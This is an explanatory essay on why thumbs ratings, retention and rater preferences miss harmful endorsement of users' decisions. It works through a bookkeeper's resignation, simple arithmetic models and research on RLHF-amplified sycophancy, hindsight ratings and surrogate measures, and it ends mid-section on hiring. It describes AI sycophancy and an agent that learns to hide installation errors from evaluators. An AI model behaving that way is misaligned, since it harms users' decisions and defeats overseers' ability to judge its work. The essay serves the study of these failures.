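# Why immediate satisfaction signals miss harmful endorsement of users' decisions

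## What satisfaction signals record, and when a decision shows its result

An immediate satisfaction signal is a measure of approval collected before anyone can know how a decision turned out. Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude collect several. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, the company counts how often users return, and paid raters compare answers and pick the better one. The company uses the results to train its assistant and decide which version to release.

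Users often ask AI assistants whether to go ahead with something. An endorsement is an answer that tells the user that their plan, decision or view of themselves is right. It is harmful when it leaves the user or others worse off than an available alternative would have. If people approve of endorsements on the spot, and companies train on that approval, assistants may come to endorse plans whatever their merit. That would be a form of sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) calls the wider reliance on short-term preference signals "alignment myopia" and argues for training that explicitly accounts for long-term well-being.

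Requests for this kind of advice are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, leaving about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of that group and career questions 26%. A survey by Elon University and The Washington Post found that 27% of US adults use chatbots for personal, emotional or social queries, according to *Your AI buddy is a sycophant, not a friend*, an opinion column in The Indian Express.

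### One decision and its timeline

Suppose a salaried bookkeeper with eight months of savings wants to resign and open a catering business. One evening she describes the plan to an assistant and asks whether she should do it, and the assistant replies that the plan sounds right. Anthropic gives a very similar example of sycophancy, in which a model agrees that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". The bookkeeper's decision might then unfold as follows, with illustrative dates.

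| Stage | When | What she knows by then |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Day 0 | Her savings, her plan, her wish to leave |
| Answer | Seconds later | The same, plus the assistant's opinion |
| Rating | Within a minute, if at all | How the answer reads and how it makes her feel |
| Action | Weeks 3 to 6 | What it was like to resign |
| First results | Months 2 to 6 | Early orders, real costs, how fast the savings shrink |
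| Final result | A year or more | Whether the business can support her |

She has learned nothing about catering between reading the answer and rating it, so her thumbs-up can reflect only what she believed when she asked and what the reply said.

### Who gives the signals, and how they reach the model

Approval affects an assistant through training and through the choice of which version to release. In training, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach a model to produce answers that people, or a model of people's preferences, score highly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them with its chosen reward signals, and an update makes higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely.

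People cannot score every response in a training run, so developers usually fit a preference model, a second model that learns from human comparisons and then scores new answers. One standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a number r and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). Developers adjust r until these probabilities fit the choices that people made. The inputs are the conversation and the wording of the answer. They don't include what the user did next or how it went, because nobody had that information when the rater chose. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude, that developers now often supplement human feedback with synthetic data generated from written specifications of how the assistant should behave.

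Satisfaction signals affect releases through A/B tests, in which random groups of users get different versions of a product. OpenAI gives a promising candidate model to a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. The results affect which model the public gets, but the test doesn't change the model's parameters.

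Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down moments after the answer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company trains its models partly on this feedback. Very few users give any. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a similar signal, the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message, and found it on about 0.1% of messages. They built a dataset of a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the response, and a label for heart or no heart, and trained a model to predict the heart. When they reviewed messages manually, they found that users reacted to an encouraging tone, a pleasant end to the conversation, and factual answers they perceived as correct. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. A heart from the bookkeeper could therefore mean that she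 found the answer sound, that she found it kind, or that she was ending the conversation.

Retention, meaning whether and how often users come back, requires no rating from her because the company reads it from its logs. OpenAI writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful enough to come back to. Retention can also be a business target. Gizmodo, citing a New York Times report, wrote that OpenAI executives had outlined a goal of raising ChatGPT's daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Han and colleagues counted a person as retained if they were still active between 8 and 14 days after their first active day. By that measure, if the bookkeeper were a new user, she would count as a success for the product before she had handed in her notice.

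Return visits are also hard to interpret. She may come back because the first answer helped, because she liked hearing it, or because the business is in trouble and she needs more advice. OpenAI says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes changes in use, such as increased advice-seeking, from outcomes, such as a user's reported satisfaction with other people, and says researchers should not substitute one for the other. Retention is also not much of an independent check on thumbs ratings. After controlling for factors such as the number of first-day prompts, Han and colleagues found that a rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day thumbs-up ratio was associated with 5% higher odds of retention, and the same rise in hearts with 8%. This correlation shows that people who like the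 answers are more likely to come back, but not that the answers served them well. Over a year or two, retention might begin to reflect results, since a user whose business failed could leave. But a departure that late is very hard to trace to one answer, and the Meta team warn that very long-term signals can be much more difficult to model.

Paid raters work on other people's questions. They typically see a prompt and two candidate answers, and choose between them by following written guidelines. A rater who picks between "go ahead" and "keep the job until you have tested demand" has no savings at stake and will never learn what happened to the bookkeeper. Raters may have an advantage over her, because the praise is not for their own plan and guidelines can instruct them to mark flattery down. Han and colleagues, however, treat this distance from the user's decision as a defect, because expert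 annotators may not share the priorities of everyday users.

### Three gaps between the rating and the result

The claim that these signals miss harmful endorsement rests on three separate gaps.

The most obvious problem with satisfaction ratings is that users give them before they see the outcome. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect of this timing in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. They built a browser extension that asks for a rating straight after a conversation and again once it detects a related later event, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Eight people used it for two weeks. The extension captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time. The two ratings differed most on trust and relevance. Trust changed at follow-up (p = 0.045), with most revisions downward. Participants attributed the changes more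 to checking outside sources and reconsidering their options than to the passage of time.

This evidence is thin because a p-value just under 0.05, on one of six qualities that eight people rated, could easily be chance, and the authors call their findings exploratory. Two weeks is also enough time to book a trip but not to open a business. Still, the finding fits the idea that people judge an answer differently after testing it, and the study shows that a company could collect hindsight ratings, which users give after learning something about the outcome.

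Waiting does not reveal how the alternative would have turned out. Suppose the bookkeeper's business survives and pays her two thirds of her old salary. To judge the advice, she would need to know how the same two years would have gone had she stayed, or had she started at weekends first. No one can observe this counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to the same person had she decided otherwise. Conversation records also don't show what would have happened had the assistant responded differently. Sharma and colleagues point out that they lack data on how the same users would have rated a different response, and Anthropic says it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

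Luck also makes results hard to judge. If the catering business fails, she can blame a rent increase, a rival across the street or a bad winter, and she may be right, since a sensible decision can fail and a foolish one can succeed. So even after she knows the result, her rating might excuse bad advice or condemn good advice that had bad luck. If people tend to blame luck for their own failed choices, late ratings will be too favorable to the answer that encouraged those choices.

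### Advice compared with tasks that show their result

Requests for code have these problems in a much milder form, if at all. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant for a script that adds up her invoices, and it stops with an error when she runs it. Her thumbs-down, a minute after the answer, already rates the result. She can ask for another version and run it on the same invoices, so she sees the alternative too. If the script fails the same way every time, the failure is not bad luck. Some faults in code, such as a security hole, surface months later. Still, for a large class of tasks an immediate signal and an outcome signal are nearly the same, and the claim about harmful endorsement should not extend to them.

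A system can learn from results even when they are delayed. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a system that ranks sales leads and learns from performance feedback. Its developers ran a 160-day A/B test in two provincial markets and report a cumulative lift of 4.7% in one (p = 0.047) and 8.7% in the other (p = 0.002), or between 1.6 and 2.7 extra conversions per sales specialist. They could measure the lift because sales are recorded and generally agreed to be successes, and because the control group showed what would have happened on average without the system.

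A/B tests of assistants already have a control group, but they lack a record of results. The company does not usually learn whether the bookkeeper resigned, and a judgement of how it went would depend partly on what she wanted from her working life. Companies can fix some of this. Anthropic, for example, proposes to interview people after they have received guidance. A randomised comparison with such follow-up could show whether users of one version ended up better off on average than users of another, though not how any one person would have fared with the other version.

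### Blind and inverted signals

The gaps explain how a signal could fail to detect harm and so score good and harmful endorsement alike. The claim that a signal scores harmful endorsement above better advice is stronger and needs its own evidence.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 users press thumbs-up when an assistant tells them to go ahead, whether or not their plan is sound. The signal is then blind to the quality of the plan. If 80 of every 100 users told to wait also press thumbs-up, training on the signal does not push the model towards either answer, and the rate of harmful endorsement will depend on the rest of its training. If only 60 do, the signal is inverted wherever waiting was the better advice, and the harder the company trains on it, the more harmful endorsement the model will produce. A signal can therefore be both blind and inverted if users cannot tell a good plan from a bad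 one at the time and like agreement more than caution.

There is fairly good evidence that satisfaction signals do not separate good answers from bad ones, and some of it comes from matters much easier to check than a career decision. Han and colleagues found that their model of heart reactions appeared to be poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering answers, such as a direct verdict when a user hands over a value judgment. They then sampled up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more answers, and so optimising harder, did not much change the share of disempowering answers. This suggests that the preference model was close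 to neutral about such answers on this test, though the prompts do not resemble ordinary use.

Raw thumbs ratings look worse. The same researchers found that Claude conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 GPT-4o update, which it withdrew for sycophancy, offers similar evidence. Neither quite establishes inversion, which would mean that users rate the better answer to the same question lower. The Claude study compared these conversations with all other rated conversations, and it measured potential for harm rather than harm itself. The researchers did see the same pattern within each subject area, which makes it less likely that the mix of topics explains it.

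Their data also contain something close to a hindsight rating. In conversations with signs that the user had already acted against their own values, often by sending a message the assistant had drafted, the share of thumbs-up was well below average. This is partly a result of the method, since the classifier counted expressions of regret among those signs. Where users had instead come to believe false things, and in some cases acted on them, ratings stayed above average, and most of those users expressed no regret.

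## The formal argument: how approval can rise while outcomes get worse

Conversation records lack the results of users' decisions and the same users' ratings of a different answer. An invented example can include both, and it shows what must be true of users for the answer that leads to worse results to get higher ratings. Formal work on learning from feedback then explains why collecting more ratings of the same kind does not correct this.

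### A thousand users and two advisers

Suppose 1,000 users each have a plan. Of these plans, 300 are good and would each gain the user 10 points if carried out. The other 700 are bad and would each lose the user 10 points. A user who drops a plan ends up at 0. Adviser A endorses every plan, while Adviser B endorses the good plans and warns against the bad ones. Users follow the advice and rate it immediately, giving a thumbs-up to 80% of endorsements and 50% of warnings.

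With adviser A everyone goes ahead, so the average outcome is (300 × 10 − 700 × 10) / 1,000 = −4. With adviser B only the good plans go ahead, so the average is 300 × 10 / 1,000 = +3. Adviser A's approval is 80%, and adviser B's is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59%. A company that chose between them by thumbs-up would release A, which leads by 21 percentage points, and its users would be 7 points worse off on average than with B.

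That margin comes entirely from the 700 people with bad plans, because both advisers endorse the good plans and earn the same ratings for doing so. Among people with bad plans, 80% approve when the adviser endorses the plan and 50% approve when the adviser warns against it. If those users could sense that their plan was weak, and fewer than half of them approved of the endorsement, B would have the higher approval rate.

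Suppose the users rate again once they know their results. Of A's 700 harmed users, 560 had pressed thumbs-up. If a share q of these 560 switch to thumbs-down, A's approval falls to 0.80 − 0.56q while B's stays at 0.59, so A still leads if q is below 0.375.

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | −4 | +3 |
| Thumbs-up on the spot | 80% | 59% |
| After results, if a quarter of harmed users switch | 66% | 59% |
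| After results, if half switch | 52% | 59% |
| After results, if half switch and warned users see the loss they avoided | 52% | 80% |

The last row changes B's score as well. A warned user who dropped her plan has no result to look at, so waiting does not improve her opinion of the warning. If she could see the loss she had avoided, and warned users then approved 80% of the time, B would score 80% and A would score lower for any q above 0. Hindsight ratings therefore help much more if people also learn what would have happened had they chosen differently.

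The threshold of 0.375 is 1 − 50/80, one minus the ratio of the two approval rates. Neither the share of bad plans nor the size of the losses affects it. A thumbs-up count depends on how many people were unhappy, not how much they lost, so if each bad plan lost 1,000 points instead of 10, A would keep its lead for the same values of q, unless the bigger losses made more people switch.

Luck makes it even harder for changed ratings to move B ahead of A. If each bad plan has a one-in-three chance of losing 50 points and a two-in-three chance of gaining 10, the average is still −10, but only about a third of the people with bad plans see a loss. Even if everyone who approved and then saw a loss switched to thumbs-down, A's approval would be about 61%, still above B's 59%.

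All the inputs are assumptions: the split between good and bad plans, the gains and losses, the approval rates of 80% and 50%, users who follow the advice, and an adviser B who never misjudges a plan. The −4, the +3, the 59% and the 0.375 follow from them by arithmetic. The thumbs ratings that Anthropic and OpenAI have described suggest that users favour agreeable answers, but not by how much when their plans are bad. Measuring q in practice would take experiments on how people learn from their own decisions.

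B's advantage depends more on its good judgement than on users heeding its warnings. If half of the warned users went ahead anyway, B's average would drop from +3 to −0.5, still well above A's. But a timid adviser who warned everyone would score 50% on approval and 0 on outcomes. If 700 of the 1,000 plans were good, A would average +4, and its higher approval would correctly mark it as better than the timid adviser. Immediate approval can therefore rank advisers correctly when the alternative to endorsing every plan is warning against every plan, but it fails when the alternative is an adviser who can tell good plans from bad ones.

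Collecting more ratings does not help, because the 21-point margin reflects a real preference for A. The standard error of the margin is about 2 points with 1,000 ratings per adviser and about 0.06 points with a million. The extra ratings would make the company more certain that users prefer A, but would not help it learn which adviser serves them better.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

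The example takes it for granted that people approve of endorsements of bad plans. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give a formal account of why they might. Their starting point is that the worth of advice lies in what the user goes on to do and what comes of it. They write this as the user's utility:

U = sum of γ^t × r(s_t, a_t; θ), from t = k to t = k + N

Here k is the moment the conversation ends and N is the number of later steps that count. At each step t, s_t is the state of the world, a_t is what the user does, and r is how good that step is for someone with preferences θ. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

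Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, so anyone who rates the answer has to estimate it. Let z be the user's state of mind at that point, including her beliefs and mood, and let EU(s, z; θ) be the utility she can expect if the world is really in state s and she acts on z. Liang and colleagues define two ways of averaging over the unknown s:

- Foresight value is the average of EU(s, z; θ) with s drawn from b(s | z), the user's own beliefs after the conversation.
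- Hindsight value is the average of EU(s, z; θ) with s drawn from P(s | w), the beliefs of a separate world model, where w is that model's internal state.

The user's state of mind z appears in both formulas because it determines what she does. If a flattering answer leads her to resign, the resignation and its consequences count towards the hindsight value too. But foresight value uses her beliefs about the state of the world, which the assistant has just had a chance to shape, while hindsight value uses the world model's estimate. The assistant's wording cannot influence that estimate if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input.

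Suppose the bookkeeper's catering business would be worth +10 to her if local demand is strong and −10 if it is weak, while staying in her job is worth 0. If the assistant answers enthusiastically, she comes to believe that strong demand is 80% likely, and she resigns. If it gives a measured answer, her estimate stays at 30%, and she keeps her job. The enthusiastic answer has a foresight value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = +6, but if the world model puts strong demand at 30%, its hindsight value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4. The measured answer has a value of 0 on both measures. Training on foresight value would therefore favour the enthusiastic answer and training on hindsight value the measured one, although actual demand is the same in both cases.

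A world model can also be wrong. If it gave strong demand a 70% probability, the enthusiastic answer would have a hindsight value of +4 and training would reward a bad endorsement. Liang and colleagues accept that such errors occur, but argue that the assistant cannot raise its hindsight score by making them worse, whereas it can always raise its foresight score by making the user more hopeful. Their definitions also treat the user's preferences θ as fixed, so they do not cover an assistant that changes what she wants from her working life.

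In an appendix, Liang and colleagues prove a result about how much hindsight an evaluator needs. Their main assumptions are that the reward at each step is bounded, the discount factor is below 1, and the evaluator is "Boltzmann-rational". A Boltzmann-rational evaluator is more likely to pick the better of two options when the gap between them is larger, and the probability follows the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry model.

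The evaluator sees the results of the first N steps and misses the rest. At each step she misses, two courses of events can differ by at most the maximum reward minus the minimum, and the discount shrinks each of these differences. Adding them up gives an upper limit on what she can be missing:

tail = γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

If the observed results of two courses of events differ in value by D, the probability that she prefers the one that looks better lies between σ(β(D − tail)) and σ(β(D + tail)). Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. As N grows, the tail shrinks towards zero, and her choices approach those of someone who could see every outcome. Ordinary RLHF is the case N = 0, where the tail is largest.

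How quickly the tail shrinks depends on the user's patience. With monthly steps, rewards between −1 and +1, and a discount factor of 0.9 a month, the tail is 18 at N = 0, about 5 after a year and below 1 after 28 months. With a factor of 0.99 a month, which describes someone who cares a good deal about her life five years from now, the tail doesn't fall below 1 for almost 44 years. The limit is a worst case, and the quality of most decisions becomes clear far sooner. But the guarantee is of little practical use for choices whose effects last decades.

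The theorem also doesn't establish the broader claim that approval misleads. With N = 0, an evaluator's choices can be badly wrong, but the theorem doesn't show that they will be, or that they will lean towards endorsement. The case for that lean comes from a separate argument about beliefs the assistant can influence, which Liang and colleagues support with training runs and a human study. The theorem's evaluator also compares two courses of events from the same starting point. A simulation can provide both, but the bookkeeper lives through only one. Finally, the theorem assumes that someone who sees a bad result weighs it correctly, so it doesn't cover a user who blames the failure on a rent increase, however long she waits.

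### Raters who see part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the general problem of people rating something they cannot fully see, of which advice is one case. In one example, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer, and an evaluator rates the agent from a log of its actions. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. When the log shows nothing about the installation, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks concealment is unlikely, the hidden failure looks like a harmless omission and scores better than a visible error, so training teaches the agent to hide errors.

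In the general version, a human sees observations o but not the full sequence of events s. She holds a belief B(s | o) about what happened and chooses between options by the value she expects under that belief. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, when each sequence of events always produces the same observations, this training favours whatever has the highest believed value, even with unlimited comparisons. They write this objective as J_obs and the true one as J.

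Lang and colleagues then prove that when the two objectives disagree about which behaviour is best, a system that is optimal only for J_obs must show at least one of two faults compared with a truly optimal system. It may lead people to overestimate its results more often, which they call deceptive inflation, or it may devote too much effort to making its good work visible, which they call overjustification. They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who uses the whole weekly meeting to go through last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

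Harmful endorsement resembles deceptive inflation, because the user overestimates the value of the advice. But the theorem does not determine which fault will appear. Under the same pressure, an assistant might learn to bury sound advice in justification so that users notice the effort. The model also fits advice imperfectly, because Lang and colleagues assume that what the human sees depends only on the state of the world. They set aside systems that tell people how things are going, such as an asset manager that reports nonexistent gains. An assistant does something similar when it tells the bookkeeper her plan is sound. The foresight value of Liang and colleagues covers this case, because it lets the answer change her beliefs directly.

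A developer might try to correct for what raters cannot see. Lang and colleagues found that even if the developer knew exactly what each rater believed and had unlimited ratings, the ratings can still be consistent with several different sets of values. For example, a rater who reads an enthusiastic answer about an untested plan might think the plan has a 30% chance of working. If she values success at +10 and failure at −10, the plan is worth −4 to her. It would also be worth −4 if she valued both success and failure at −4. She would rate such answers identically in the two cases, so the developer could not tell from any number of these ratings whether she cares if the plan works. Ratings she gave with other odds in mind, or after seeing results, could distinguish the two cases.

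The ambiguity vanishes in some situations. In four small simulated settings, standard training never found the best behaviour, while a version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. To use that version outside a simulation, a developer would have to know what each user believes, which differs from person to person.

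Lang and colleagues also note that the problem disappears if the human knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly about the world, because believed value and true value then coincide. In the example of the two advisers, a user who knew that A endorses everything would learn nothing from its endorsement, so she would still put her plan's chances at 30% and have no reason to thank A for its opinion. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. A weaker form seems possible, since people who have seen an assistant praise several poor ideas may discount its praise.

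*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues more broadly that picking the better of two answers reduces a rater's complicated preference to one choice, which still captures surface features such as agreement with the user. On this view, sycophancy is a structural result of training on positive preferences, and no amount of preference data can remove it. The claim about the amount of data agrees with the results above. The claim that every such signal has this fault goes beyond them, because whether ratings favour agreement depends on which answers raters compare and how strongly they prefer one to another.

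### How training enlarges a small tilt towards agreement

A 21-point gap in approval is large, but a much smaller one can matter if training magnifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this happens. It considers prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divides the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct them. Training pushes the model to earn a high reward while staying close to its original behaviour. Each answer's probability after training is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(β × reward), where β sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers.

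From this they derive that agreement becomes more common exactly when, among the answers the original model would have produced, agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than correcting ones. When training is gentle, the condition simplifies to agreeing answers having a higher average reward.

In the simplest case, raters choose between one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, and they prefer the agreeing one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of log(55/45), or about 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by (55/45)^β, so a large β turns a slight preference among raters into almost constant agreement. A model that originally agreed half the time would agree 55% of the time at β = 1, 73% at β = 5, 88% at β = 10 and 98% at β = 20.

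The change in behaviour also depends on the original model, because in the formula it is proportional to the original share of agreeing answers multiplied by the original share of correcting ones. At β = 10, a model that originally agreed with a false belief once in a thousand times would still do so in fewer than 1% of cases, while one that started at 5% would reach 28%. By this reasoning, assistants should be more vulnerable on questions where their original answers are mixed. Whether a particular person should leave a particular job is probably one of those questions.

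Strong training can also increase agreement when gentle training would not. The exponential gives great weight to the highest rewards, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can increase agreement overall even if correcting answers score better on average. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N selection, in which a developer keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. Sharma and colleagues used this method to test Anthropic's preference model. The theory predicts a near-neutral result like theirs when reward and disempowerment are nearly uncorrelated among the model's answers.

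Shapira and colleagues trace the tilt in the reward to how raters compare agreeing answers with correcting ones. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, log(P/(1 − P)), and average over pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers earn a higher average reward if and only if this average is positive. If the model is only approximate, agreeing answers still earn a higher average reward when the raters' bias toward agreement is large enough to outweigh the error.

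The learned reward can favor correction even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth, where the correction is exceptionally good, they prefer the correction 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all the comparisons. The average log-odds of preferring agreement are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the learned reward leans slightly towards correction. A correction that nearly all raters prefer can offset many mild preferences for agreement, so the tilt depends on whether the model ever produces such corrections for raters to compare.

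To see how common the tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion, such as a wrong answer the user thought might be right. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

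These results support the mechanism but also show its limits, since optimising for reward made the model more willing to correct the user on most of the prompts. The questions had known answers, though, so a rater or a reward model had some chance of recognising the truth. A business plan can't be checked that way when the advice is given, and the share of prompts where reward favours agreement could be quite different for decisions. The proofs also assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which real training only approximates.

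Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people favour answers that match their own mistaken beliefs. They did not test this, but it would apply to thumbs ratings, which come from the users who wrote the prompts.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement, which is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. In the 55–45 case, a penalty of log(55/45) leaves the model agreeing as often as it did before training. To apply the penalty, a developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which they warn is often implicit. The developer also has to know which of the user's beliefs are false. Someone can look that up for a trivia question, but immediate ratings don't reveal that the 700 bad plans are bad.

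### When users find out the truth

Users may prefer agreement even if they are not vain. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) shows this with an economic model of news outlets. A reader who isn't sure how good an outlet is will reasonably think better of it when its reports match what she already believes. Outlets that want a reputation for quality therefore slant their reports towards their readers' prior beliefs, and they can do so even when it leaves everyone in the market worse off.

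A simplified example with invented numbers applies the idea to advice. A user thinks her plan is 80% likely to be sound. She thinks her adviser is equally likely to be skilled, and right 90% of the time, or a guesser, and right half the time. She assumes the adviser answers honestly. A skilled adviser would endorse the plan with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a guesser with probability 0.5. After an endorsement, she should raise her estimate that the adviser is skilled from 50% to about 60%. After a warning, she should lower it to about 34%. An adviser who knew the plan was unsound, and cared only about looking skilled, would therefore endorse it.

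The adviser's incentive changes if she may later learn whether the plan was sound. Once she knows that it was unsound, her estimate of the probability that the adviser is skilled drops to 17% if it endorsed the plan and rises to 64% if it warned her. With these numbers, honesty is better for the adviser's reputation when the chance that she finds out is above about 35%. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model also predicts that slant is less severe when consumers receive independent evidence about the true state of the world.

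For an assistant, that evidence might be an accountant's opinion, a friend in the trade or a few months of orders. But a warned user may drop her plan and never learn whether the warning was right. If only users who go ahead can find out, their chance of finding out must be above about 59% before a warning is better for the adviser's reputation. Feedback is therefore a weaker safeguard when only people who act can get it.

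The argument about approval should therefore be weaker when users learn the truth quickly, as with the invoice script, and from a source the assistant doesn't control. The model assumes that consumers correctly interpret what they learn, though, and Gentzkow and Shapiro did not test the analogy to AI assistants.

### When an early measure can stand in for a later one

Researchers in medicine and economics have long had to judge treatments by early signs, called surrogates, because survival or lifetime earnings take years to observe. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition for when a surrogate is good enough. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, knowing which treatment they received should not help predict their eventual outcome. In symbols, this is W ⊥ Y | S, where W is the treatment, Y the outcome and S the surrogate. The condition may also account for what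 researchers knew about people before treatment.

In the two-adviser example, the treatment is the adviser, the surrogate is the thumbs rating, and the outcome is how the plan went. The average outcomes are as follows.

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who pressed thumbs-up | −4.0 | +4.1 |
| Users who pressed thumbs-down | −4.0 | +1.5 |

If thumbs ratings met Prentice's condition, the two columns would be the same, but they differ by about 8 points for users who approved. Adviser A's satisfied users are also no better off than its dissatisfied ones, so A's ratings don't predict outcomes.

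In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measures into one prediction of a later outcome. Researchers learn how the early measures predict the outcome in a group where both were recorded, then apply that prediction to a trial that has only early measures. Besides Prentice's condition, the method needs what the paper calls comparability, meaning that the link between early measures and outcomes is the same in the first group and in the trial.

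A company that had only offered adviser B would see an average outcome of +4.1 after a thumbs-up and +1.5 after a thumbs-down. If it then tested adviser A and saw 80% approval, it would predict an average outcome of 0.8 × 4.1 + 0.2 × 1.5, or about +3.5. The true average is −4. Athey and colleagues give a similar warning about advertising. Clicks on informative advertisements may correlate with purchases, but a clickbait advertisement raises clicks without increasing interest in the product. Pooling results from both advisers' users would not make the rating a reliable surrogate. If half of the pooled users came from each adviser, the predicted gap between A and B would be about 0.05 points, while the true gap is 7.

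A company cannot detect this failure from ratings alone. Athey and colleagues show that Prentice's condition cannot be tested unless some data set records the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome for the same people. If the condition fails and the outcome has no natural upper or lower limit, an effect of any size is consistent with the data. Using several early measures usually reduces the bias. In the advertising example, time spent on the website provides information that clicks miss. Adding measures helps less if they all respond to flattery, as thumbs ratings and return visits both may.

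Early measures can still work well, as a job-training programme in California shows. Welfare recipients in Riverside County were randomly assigned to the programme or to a control group, and researchers followed them for nine years. Over that period, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues tested whether early data could have revealed this effect sooner. They hid Riverside's long-term results and used data on 13,725 people at three other sites to estimate how early employment, earnings and welfare receipt predicted later employment.

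With six quarters of early data, their index estimated the effect at 6.1 points, with a standard error about 35% smaller than that of the full nine-year estimate. Averaging employment over the first six quarters gave a higher estimate, 11.7 points, because the programme's early benefits faded. One quarter of data was not enough even for the index, which estimated the effect at 1.1 points.

The early measures in this study tracked the outcome itself, through whether people had work and what they earned. They did not include how much participants liked the programme on the first day. For the bookkeeper, the equivalent would be her orders, costs and remaining savings after a few months, which a company could learn only by asking her. The company would also need to have recorded the advice, early reports and eventual results of a group of earlier users, to check that the early reports predicted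 the results whichever answer people had received. Athey and colleagues propose that researchers build a library of early measures that have passed this kind of test in several studies, so that new trials can reuse them.

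## What people learn from how their own decisions turned out

A year after the bookkeeper resigns, a company could ask her to rate the advice again. By then she would know her actual orders and costs, but her second rating would be better than the first only if she could tell from those results whether the advice had been good. Psychologists have studied this ability since the 1970s, mostly with hiring decisions, gambles and medical cases. They have found that people draw the wrong lesson from experience in several ways, and that waiting longer prevents only some of these mistakes.

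### Choices that leave no result

A manager learns how the people he hired perform, but not how the people he turned away would have performed. Einhorn and Hogarth use this case in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981) to summarise the model from their 1978 article *Confidence in Judgment*. In the model, someone acts on his own judgement and then checks it against the results. The results he sees depend partly on his skill, but also on the base rate (the share of all candidates who would do well), on how few candidates he accepts, and on whether his treatment of the people he accepts changes how they perform. Einhorn and Hogarth found a wide range of conditions in which someone can learn to be confident in poor judgement and stay confident.

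For example, suppose 200 people apply for 50 jobs, and 120 of them would do well. The manager believes he can spot talent from a handshake, but his choices are no better than a lottery. Of the 50 people he hires, 30 would do well without help, the same 60% as in the whole pool. He then gives every new employee a good mentor, and half of the 20 who would have struggled do well instead.

| | Hired (50) | Turned away (150) |
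|---|---|---|
| Would do well unaided | 30 | 90 |
| Would do well with a mentor | 40 | 120 |
| Success rate with a mentor | 80% | 80% |
| Manager sees the result | Yes | No |

A manager sees 40 of his 50 hires succeed and credits the handshake he used to choose them. With the same mentors, the people he rejected would have succeeded at the same rate. Even if his choices had been worse than a lottery, so that only half of his hires would have done well without mentors, about 75% would have succeeded with them.

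Real skill can look like incompetence for similar reasons. Suppose a manager fills 50 specialist posts from a pool in which one candidate in ten would do well. If she picks good candidates at three times the rate of random selection, she sees 15 of her hires succeed and 35 fail. If neither manager's hires had mentors, the handshake manager's success rate would be twice hers.

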